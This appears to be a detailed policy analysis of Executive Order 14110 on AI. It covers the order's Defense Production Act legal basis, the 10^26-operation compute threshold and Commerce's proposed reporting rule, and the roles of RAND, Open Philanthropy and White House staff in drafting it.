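The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A week after the order's signing, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) reported that this national security law would now apply to companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

The order did not specify which part of the Act it relied on. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, identified section 705 as the main basis, and Commerce later confirmed this. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 order had already passed this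 power to Commerce, where it belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

The Act's information power is separate from the president's better-known powers under the Act to make companies put government contracts first and to subsidise the production of essential goods. The Biden administration had used the first of these during the Covid pandemic, but Section 4.2 involved neither power.

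Republicans attacked the legal basis at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, published as *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, said that the country was not at war and that AI would not go away, so the new powers had no natural end. She called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She also cited a letter to Commerce from the attorneys general of 20 states, who argued that the Act let the government promote production but not serve as a gatekeeper for new technology.

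Three of the four witnesses agreed with her. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by curtailing innovation with a law meant to encourage production. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute objected that the president had acted while Congress was still debating the issue. R Street's later summary, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, left out the opposing witness.

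Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, made the most detailed legal case:

- The United States already led the world in supplying AI, so there was no shortage for the Act to remedy.
- Section 4.2 would not increase production, because it only gathered information about risks.
- The Act could not let a president skip ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI.

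Chilson also told Mace that the order offered no principle that would stop a president from demanding the same reports from companies in any new field.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, defended the order. She said that the administration had used the Act in the absence of congressional action, and that Congress could fix the problem by passing a law. Her argument explains the administration's motive but does not answer the legal objection, because a lack of new legislation does not expand what an old statute authorizes.

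Some critics at the hearing described a stricter rule than the one in the order. Mace said firms would have to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order required reports on "an ongoing basis", and Commerce later proposed quarterly ones. Huddleston said developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, but the order required companies to report test results, not to let the government run the tests.

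Commerce published its full legal argument in September 2024. It reasoned that makers of military equipment, satellites and security software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could greatly improve their products. The government therefore needed to know which American companies were building such models and whether the defence industry could rely on them. Commerce argued that the government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents, and details of security measures because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

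This argument counters part of Chilson's case. Section 705 covers studies of what an industry can do, and the government may want such a study even when there is no shortage. A survey does not increase production by itself. Congress has also expanded the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, so the absence of a war does not settle whether the Act applies.

But Commerce made this case ten months after Biden signed the order and six months after the hearing, so its lawyers may have built it partly to meet the objections. The order's wording gives the defence some support, because it directed Commerce to act "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which refers to supply. The drafters had evidently thought about the Act's purpose from the start, even if their main concern was safety. A paper from the Mercatus Center,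 a free-market research centre, stressed that broader worries about harm, such as discrimination and lost jobs, lay behind the order. That is true of the order as a whole but less so of section 4.2, which dealt with weapons, hacking, security and loss of control.

The more persuasive objection concerns how the government had used section 705 before. The Institute for Law & AI considered the arguments about production and emergencies legally dubious, but it still found the order's use of the power unusual. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas section 4.2 created a reporting system with no end date. The bureau had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on their owners and workers. An article in Lawfare similarly argued that governing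 frontier models through this part of the Act ran counter to its intended marginal role.

Section 705 is worded broadly enough that the government had a serious defence, at least for a survey limited to facts about models and clusters. The demand for continuing reports on subjects such as self-replication was harder to defend. No company had sued when the Institute for Law & AI wrote in mid-2024, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled.

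### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

The order's critics also argued that compute measures the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler support thresholds but concede that training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for harm. Some models above a threshold may be harmless, and a small model trained on dangerous material could be a serious threat. The order dealt with one such case through its lower biological threshold.

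A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a model below the threshold next year may match one above it today. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, to get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the operations.

Improvements made after the main training run create a further gap. Developers usually refine a model with extra training on selected examples and human feedback. Heim and Koessler cite research that found such improvements could be equivalent to increasing training compute five to twenty times. A fivefold gain would make a model trained with 2.2 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-4, perform like one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold. The extra training usually adds only about 1 per cent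 to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models Heim and Koessler knew of, so the model's total would stay far below the threshold.

For this reason, counting the extra compute does little to close the gap. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving it out, because the scaling laws describe only the main run and other companies may refine the same model many times. Commerce instead included refinement in its definition of training, as the European Union also suggests. The choice would have made little difference if refinement still took as little compute as it did in 2024.

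Training compute also excludes inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model that works through a problem at length can outperform the same model answering at once, with no change in its training compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* left this problem unresolved. Weil and colleagues accept that a threshold based solely on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference. They argue that the measure still has some value because, for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to do better.

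Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, became a prominent critic of thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether compute tracks risk and warns that any threshold may soon be obsolete. They agree that she has identified real difficulties but think she misjudges what a threshold is for. They are not neutral, since Heim had proposed a threshold and Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked at the same centre.

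Their defence is that compute works as an "initial filter". A regulator uses it to decide which models to look at, then relies on tests to decide what the developer must do. For that first step, compute has practical advantages over better measures of risk:

- A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist.
- It is cheap to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model.
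- It is hard to evade, because cutting the compute generally makes the model weaker.
- It rises with cost, so the rule spares small companies.

The order fits this description fairly well. Companies had to report models that crossed the threshold but faced no restrictions on them, so catching a harmless model only created some paperwork. The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. Companies didn't have to report those, so the government would never see the test results that are supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

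All sides agree that a threshold needs regular revision, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But a regulator should raise it if experience shows that models above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing lets many small developers reach it. Weil and colleagues expect any law without a way to update its threshold to stop covering the right models. The order let Commerce update its threshold, so obsolescence was less of a design flaw than the critics suggested, though avoiding it depended on Commerce using that power.

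### Models above the line

The best official evidence is a September 2024 Commerce estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them large technology companies. The thresholds spared small firms, but they gave the government almost no information about models already in use, because virtually none of those models exceeded them.

The threshold was therefore probably too high to give the government much information about finished models during its first year. The companies still had to report plans, and anyone with a large enough cluster had to report it. These reports could have warned officials about the next generation of models, which was the purpose *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed, but they would not have included compulsory test results for GPT-4 or its rivals.

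If the compute used to train the largest models had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have passed 10^26 operations in the spring of 2024. Commerce's statement suggests that few models had passed that level by September. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still placed 10^26 above the frontier and 10^25 at it. Both may have been out of date, because most developers do not disclose how much compute they use.

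Extrapolating the fourfold trend gives about 3.5 × 10^26 operations for the largest model of March 2025. For later models, outsiders mostly have to estimate the total from the chips a company owns and how long it trained the model. Compulsory reports would have given the government the actual totals, but Trump ended the requirement at about the time models above the threshold were becoming likely.

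The order was in force for fifteen months, too short a time to test the claim that better algorithms would make the threshold useless. During that time, the threshold's main fault was that it started too high, and Commerce did not change the 10^26 figure.

### What Commerce did

The government collected its first reports through a compulsory survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Act requires Commerce to keep this information confidential, so the public does not know which companies answered or what they disclosed.

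On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to turn the single survey into a permanent system, and it took comments until 11 October. Under the proposal, a company or person in the United States would have to notify the bureau by email each quarter if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, acquired a reportable cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, weights, tests and other risks, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

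The six-month forecast was important because a cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, well within one quarter. If companies had reported only past activity, the government could have learned of a model only after its developer had finished it.

The proposal kept the main threshold but raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models.

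The rule also specified how to count operations. Much of AI training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which the rule would count as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report half the total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would appear to be 0.75 × 10^26 and escape the requirement. Heim and Koessler had found no standard method of counting but thought the exact details mattered little when training compute was growing so fast. Still, a factor of two could decide whether a company close to the threshold had to report.

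For clusters, the rule specified the theoretical maximum speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. The rule did not specify a number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so owners could still have disagreed about a cluster's capacity.

The bureau estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies shared the work equally. That is a small burden for a business that can afford to train a model on this scale. The security of the information was a more serious worry. Mace had reminded the hearing that hackers broke into Raimondo's email account in 2023, and the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

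Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal section 705 or cancel the 2012 order that delegated its authority to Commerce. Another president could order similar reports without a new AI law, as long as Congress kept the Act in force. The Act's most recent renewal, in 2019, ran until September 2025.

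## What part did outside researchers and their funders play?

RAND, a non-profit research organisation that runs four research centres for the federal government, has acknowledged helping the White House with Executive Order 14110, but describes a smaller role than its critics do. RAND and its critics disagree about how much of the text it wrote, and about whether the foundation that paid for some of its work gained influence over the policy. Many of the critics' claims come from a December 2023 Politico article and from letters by Ted Cruz, who was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and opposed the order.

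### RAND's accounts of its role

Cruz summarised Politico's findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny said a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which deals with safety and security.

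In 2025, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*).

These statements are compatible, since Matheny could have known about his staff's work without writing any of it, and a recommendation can take the form of draft text. But RAND's description of its role became vaguer over time. It first said it had helped draft the order, and later that it had provided expertise that informed it. By 2025, RAND had a reason to play down its part, because it was offering analysis to an administration that had revoked the order. Cruz had a reason to play it up, because a large role for RAND supported his case against the order.

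White House staff who wanted advice on AI in 2023 could call former colleagues at RAND who knew how the government worked. Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security, with posts on the NSC staff and at OSTP, before he moved to RAND in July 2022, according to his official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked at both offices. He and Matheny had earlier worked at the intelligence agencies' research arm.

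### Did the order adopt Alstott's six recommendations?

Cruz also argued that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before the signing. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to oversee powerful AI at every stage, from the chips to the training run to the release. He gave these opinions as his own, not RAND's.

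The table compares his recommendations with section 4 of the order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them | Required reports on clusters, set no security standard for them, and planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers |
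| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft and leaks | Made companies above 10^26 operations describe their protections, but did not require any |
| Have independent assessors review the most advanced models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made companies report their own test results, with no power to hold back a model |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing |
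| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | Told OSTP to encourage sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders and customers |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same OSTP framework and made screening a condition of federal research funding, but set no length |

Section 4 deals with five of Alstott's six subjects but adopts none of his recommendations in full. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong if "captures" means that the order did what Alstott asked. Even on a looser reading, the order leaves out the safe harbour.

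The order often differed greatly from Alstott's recommendations. His example of a reportable cluster had more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order's threshold was equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, 32 times as many. His third recommendation, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, was for assessments before training, during it and before release. The nearest equivalent in the order was an instruction to the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could help with weapons.

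Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help terrorists and other non-state groups cause a pandemic, but the drafters treated this as an open question. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate the danger and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

The gene synthesis provisions come closest to what Alstott wanted. Gene synthesis companies make custom DNA, so screening could stop someone from buying the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen. The order told agencies that fund life-science research to require their grant recipients to buy from sellers that screened. This gave sellers a commercial reason to screen, though the order did not oblige all of them to. The order also called for continually updating the list of dangerous sequences, as Alstott had.

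The most specific match is the 10^26 figure, but Alstott was not the first to publish it. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested it in a July 2023 appendix as an example of where a regulator might draw the line. Alstott described 10^26 as several times larger than any AI system made before, and it is the first power of ten above the outside estimate for GPT-4. Alstott and the drafters could both have taken the figure from the July paper, or they could have chosen it separately as a round number just beyond existing models.

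### Why the match does not show who influenced whom

Officials were preparing executive action by June 2023, so a draft could already have included the threshold when Alstott testified in September. If Politico was right that RAND supplied text, he may have been repeating a figure he had already suggested privately. He could also have learned it from the officials he was helping, or reached it together with the NSC staff, who had long treated compute as the best measure of AI progress.

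Alstott noted that the testimony built on what Matheny had told Congress about AI several months earlier. This makes it more plausible that RAND's ideas reached the White House before September, but the drafters could have read that public testimony without any special access.

The differences between the testimony and the order are just as hard to interpret. The White House may have rejected Alstott's stronger measures, or economic officials may have weakened them. The limits of the drafters' legal authority could also explain the differences. Alstott was speaking to senators, who could pass a law requiring security measures or independent reviews. The drafters were relying on a power to collect information, so they could make companies describe their security but had a much weaker basis for making companies improve it.

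### Open Philanthropy's money

The argument about outside influence goes beyond RAND because one foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), funded several of the organisations involved. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

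After supporting RAND in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it another $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, recommended the gift. Matheny divided the money between a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new research centre on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Cruz said the foundation gave RAND $16 million in 2023. If he was counting the same two gifts, the earlier one was about $5.5 million.

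The foundation publicly described the $10.5 million as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The description does not mention the executive order, and neither Cruz nor Open Philanthropy has shown that the money paid for the time RAND's staff spent on the order. RAND also had federal contracts, and its researchers could have helped the White House under one of those or in the ordinary course of their work.

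The foundation had closer financial ties to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny was the founding director. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding in that period, according to the Washington Examiner. Ben Buchanan led a CSET project on AI and cyber security before he joined the White House.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the third recipient. It pays for fellows interested in AI and other technologies to work in government offices and think tanks, including RAND. Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Critics see a conflict of interest when a fellow works on policies that matter to the fellowship's funder. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington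 Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Cruz, citing a March 2024 *New York Post* report, said that Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI jobs on the NSC staff and at the Defense and Commerce departments. That would have put people with ties to the foundation close to the officials who carried out the order. In his letters to RAND and Commerce, however, Cruz did not name any Horizon fellow who had written part of the order.

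Congress relied on the same group of experts. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists three witnesses at Alstott's hearing, including Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director. Two of the three, Alstott and Murdick, came from organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. This may reflect the foundation's reach, or how few institutions in Washington specialised in AI and security.

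### Staff on loan and Buchanan's case

Some officials worked for the White House on loan from universities or non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The lending institution usually continues to pay the official's salary, and the government can reimburse some or all of it.

The public knows little about how widely agencies use these assignments. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cited a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors saw advantages in the assignments but found that the government's central personnel office had no complete record of them and did not know how often agencies used them.

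Buchanan's case is the best documented among the officials who worked on AI in 2023. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained through the Freedom of Information Act and reported on in April 2026 recorded that Matheny had used an IPA assignment to bring Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Matheny served there from March 2021 to June 2022. The documents are better evidence of his early importance to the AI group than Buchanan's own interview.

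Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. This weakens the suggestion that Open Philanthropy was paying for a White House official. But Buchanan still had a job at Georgetown to return to, which some critics would say gave him a reason to keep CSET's main donor happy. The newspaper did not report whether the same terms applied in 2023, when he was working on the order.

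Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government and Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself accepted that ties to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

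Buchanan's account of his own views fits that explanation. He told ChinaTalk that he became interested in AI in 2014 and 2015 and became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020, before he entered government. But Open Philanthropy had begun funding CSET in 2019, so these dates don't establish that his views came before that funding.

The practice also predated the order and involved more than one foundation. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Ben Winters of the privacy group EPIC described an earlier case. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of an official who became OSTP's chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other OSTP staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Cruz also used the Schmidt case, so the objection came from both a group that wanted stricter AI rules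 and a senator who wanted fewer.

### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz began with the agencies carrying out the order. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to Gina Raimondo at the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), and he sent similar requests to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He asked for a list of borrowed staff, their duties and their agreements by 15 July.

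Cruz reasoned that borrowed staff might have done the work, because agencies had finished all the order's 180-day tasks by April although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. This was a guess, and he acknowledged in the same letter that agencies could also have reassigned their own employees. Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the government had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. Even a complete answer to the letter would have revealed more about who carried out the order than about who wrote it.

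In his September letter to Matheny, Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its role in drafting the order, identify everyone who had advised the government on it before its publication, and list its federal funding for work on AI and misinformation. He set a deadline of 27 September. He also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor social media, a charge that had little to do with section 4's reporting rules.

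Late in 2024 Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy should have registered as foreign agents. He focused on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute where several of the researchers who had proposed compute thresholds worked. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he pointed to a conference the centre had co-hosted in San Francisco, its lobbying of American officials and its policy comments. Policy institutes commonly do these things, and they are not evidence that the centre wrote any of the order.

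Cruz was careless with some details. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although it was a separate foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but the reporting rules applied only to the largest models and clusters. His letters usefully collect published facts, but his conclusions need checking against the original documents.

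### Ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. For much of the period, the foundation that funded CSET and RAND depended on a donor who owned part of an AI developer.

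On 19 September 2023, the day of Alstott's testimony, Anthropic named Matheny as one of five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body with the power to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, and their task was to make it balance its investors' interests against the public's. Matheny therefore had a formal role in governing a company that the order would regulate.

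Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in the online commentary *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Cruz was therefore about nine months out of date when he wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a trustee. But Matheny did hold the position during the last six weeks of drafting and when Biden signed the order.

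Three officials who worked on AI policy in 2023 later joined or advised Anthropic:

- Elizabeth Kelly of the National Economic Council joined in March 2025 as head of beneficial deployments.
- Tarun Chhabra of the NSC staff joined later in 2025.
- Buchanan was advising the company by late 2025.

The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported the first two hires. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* reviewed the later careers of 35 Biden staffers who had worked on AI and found that most of the prominent ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

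A job that someone takes in 2025 cannot by itself explain a decision they made in 2023. It would matter if the official had discussed a job before the decision or had reason to expect one, but no evidence of either has come out about Kelly, Chhabra or Buchanan. Anthropic may have hired them because it liked their views. This is plausible because Anthropic supports chip export controls, which Chhabra and Buchanan had helped to design.

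People moving into government could have affected policy more directly. Cruz named Tantum Collins of the NSC staff, apparently the Teddy Collins of Buchanan's group, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. He also named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up his seat on Anthropic's Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute. Biden had already signed the order by then, so Christiano's appointment is relevant to how the government carried out the order, not to its drafting.

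### Technical help or a funder's agenda?

The innocent explanation is that an understaffed government asked experts for help. In March 2023 Matheny told senators, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), that assessing AI required expertise concentrated in the private sector. Officials had a few months to write a long order covering weapons, biology and computing. RAND had advised the government on security for decades and employed people who had recently left the White House. The White House would have had reason to consult RAND even if Open Philanthropy had never funded it. The order's weaker measures are also consistent with officials taking advice but making their own decisions.

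The suspicious explanation is based partly on Matheny's own words. Fox News quoted a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum in which he encouraged members of the movement to take government jobs and said that even fairly junior positions could have "incredible influence". He said they could also influence the government by working for contractors and think tanks. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since placed people who shared his fears about AI in all three kinds of job. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

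The speech is good evidence that Matheny hoped to influence the government by getting like-minded people into it. It is much weaker evidence about the order, which came six years later, and encouraging people to enter public service is not improper. Section 4 did not obviously serve Moskovitz's financial interest. Its reporting duties applied to the largest developers, probably including Anthropic, and not to smaller rivals. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies, but a few hundred hours of paperwork a year would hardly stop a competitor that could afford to train a model above the threshold.

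Both explanations could be partly true. A foundation can fund experts because it shares their concerns, and officials can then ask those experts for honest advice. In that case nobody gives improper instructions, but the donor still affects which experts are available to the government. Civil rights and labour groups also had access to the White House, though there is no comparable report that they supplied draft text.

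Several kinds of record would help to separate the two:

- RAND's drafts, with dates, and the White House versions from just before and after they arrived, would show what RAND added and what officials had already written.
- The original requests would show whether officials asked RAND for technical answers or RAND offered a policy, and whether they asked other groups for text too.
- Time sheets and contracts would show whether Open Philanthropy's gift or federal money paid for the work.
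- Letters between the foundation and RAND would show whether the funder discussed the order with them before Biden signed it.
- Ethics agreements would show whether officials with ties to CSET or the companies had to stay out of any decisions.

Cruz's questions to RAND would have produced some of this, but it is unclear whether RAND answered them. His party was in the minority when he wrote, so he had little power to insist on answers. Republicans won the Senate that November, and he became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the order. The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article mentioned his letters to the agencies but reported no findings from them, and his office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

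## How much came from technical advisers and how much from political leaders?

Political leaders decided that the White House would act on AI in 2023, how fast it would move and how many subjects the executive order would cover. Technical advisers, inside and outside government, probably supplied most of the content of the order's safety provisions. The leaders' role is better documented because reporters covered their meetings at the time, while the White House has never published its drafts. No public account names the official who proposed using the Defense Production Act or chose 10^26 operations as the threshold.

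### Eight decisions and who made them

The balance between technical advisers and political leaders varied by decision, so the table lists each decision separately. The entries in the third column are inferences from people's formal powers, since nobody is known to have tried to block any of these measures. Biden could have stopped the order by refusing to sign it, but the column also names people below him whose objection would probably have been enough.

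| Decision | Best-documented originator | Who could have stopped it | Evidence on the originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI a priority | Zients and Biden, reacting to ChatGPT | Biden, or Zients by giving it less time | Good: several press reports from 2023, though mostly based on White House officials |
| Asking companies for commitments | Reed's office | Biden or Zients | Fair: one profile of Reed, which fits the dates of the meetings |
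| Wording of the commitments | Reed's office and the companies, with Buchanan as one author | Reed, or any company for itself | Weak: the same profile and a phrase in a 2026 article |
| Using an executive order | Nobody named; Reed ran the work | Biden | Weak on who proposed it |
| Using the Defense Production Act | Nobody named | Biden, Reed or the Justice Department's lawyers | None |
| Setting the threshold at 10^26 | Nobody in government named; outside researchers had already published the figure | Biden, Reed, or Raimondo when her department reviewed the draft | None on who put it in the order |
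| Civil rights and labour provisions | Nelson's OSTP team for the civil rights ideas; advocacy groups and unions for the pressure | Biden or Reed | Fair for civil rights, weak for labour |
| Timing | Biden and Zients for the speed; nobody named for the date | Biden or Zients | Fair for the speed, weak for the date |

Buchanan appears in the third row because *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes him as an author of the 2023 pledge. Scola's earlier profile of Reed mentioned only Reed's office and the companies. Buchanan became special adviser partway through the talks, so he is more likely to have worked on the later drafts than on the original request. Sanger also quoted him in the article, so the description may have come from Buchanan himself.

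Buchanan told Sanger that officials "recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that Biden issued the order for this reason. The White House was already promising an order on the day it announced the commitments, which supports his account. But he spoke of officials as a group, so his account does not show who first argued for an order.

The link to earlier staff work is fairly clear for civil rights. At the CSIS event in December 2024, Buchanan said the order took up much of the vision in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (transcript also in The Cipher Brief, 2024). In June 2023, the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) had also presented the Blueprint and the chief executives' visit as parts of one programme. Civil rights was therefore part of the president's public position on AI four months before he signed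 the order.

The evidence on labour is thinner. *Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the order's principles took account of the views of labour unions, industry, academics and others, but not which provisions the unions asked for.

### What the technical staff added

The best argument for crediting the staff is that few others in the White House could have designed the reporting requirement. It depended on the link between compute and capability, which the NSC compute group had been working with since 2021. Reed thought common sense was enough for technology policy, and press reports from the time do not describe Biden or Zients working on the technical details.

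Buchanan gave ChinaTalk much the same explanation of his own influence. He said that people should win policy arguments with data, not passion, and that in a normal administration an official who understands the technology has a large advantage. He accepted that money and lobbying also affect decisions, though he thought facts had mostly settled the arguments in his field. He said he had "more control" once he was working with the chief of staff's office on domestic policy. He held that job while the White House was writing the order, which suggests he had real authority over it.

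Dean Ball gave Statecraft a fuller account of how staff gain influence, based on his time as an OSTP adviser in Trump's White House. He held the pen on the AI Action Plan of 2025, but he did not think the pen was enough:

- Staff need to arrive with their ideas already worked out. Ball had done most of his research before he joined, and he concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas.
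- They have to be useful and quick in meetings. AI gave Ball an opening because many officials had no settled way of thinking about it, and he estimated that a chief of staff looks only about ten days ahead.
- They need good relations with the agencies. Ball visited them in person, on the advice of a former official.
- They need support from above. If an agency still refuses to act after persuasion, the last resort is a call to the chief of staff.
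- A deadline helps, and an event at which the president will speak helps more.

Much of this matches what happened in 2023. Buchanan and his colleagues had written about computing power before they entered government, and he later moved to the office that could give him the most support. The British summit also gave staff a useful deadline.

However, Ball probably had more freedom over his text than any drafter had in 2023. His plan consisted of recommendations, so he could decide how agencies would clear it. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, in effect running 20 to 40 small clearance processes at once. Biden's order gave the departments instructions, so they had more reason to fight over the wording. Ball may also have been biased about the importance of advisers because he was one, although he readily said that others would be better at carrying out his plan.

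Without its technical staff, the White House would probably still have obtained commitments and issued an order, because public alarm over ChatGPT and Zients's demand for speed did not depend on that staff. But the order's safety section would have been different. Officials might have defined the covered models only by their dangerous abilities, or left the whole definition to the Commerce Department. They might also have relied more on the companies for technical advice.

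### What the political leaders added

The staff believed compute was important, but this did not lead to any reporting requirement for American developers in 2021 or 2022, when most senior officials were busy with other things. The requirement followed within months of Biden and Zients making AI a priority.

Under Commerce's later reading of the Defense Production Act, Raimondo could in principle have used the Act to survey AI companies without a new executive order, but her department did so only after Biden told it to. This suggests that presidential direction mattered, but it is not conclusive, because staff may have seen no need for such reports before GPT-4.

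The leaders also broadened the range of subjects covered. An NSC official has little reason to write about health care or employers who use AI. Reed could bring those subjects together because the policy councils for security, the economy and science all came to his Roosevelt Room meetings. He also had a different worry from the compute group. In *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, he said the country had to prepare for AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not". Biden shared this concern about fake voices and images. The labelling provisions are therefore the clearest case of leaders supplying some of the content as well as approving it.

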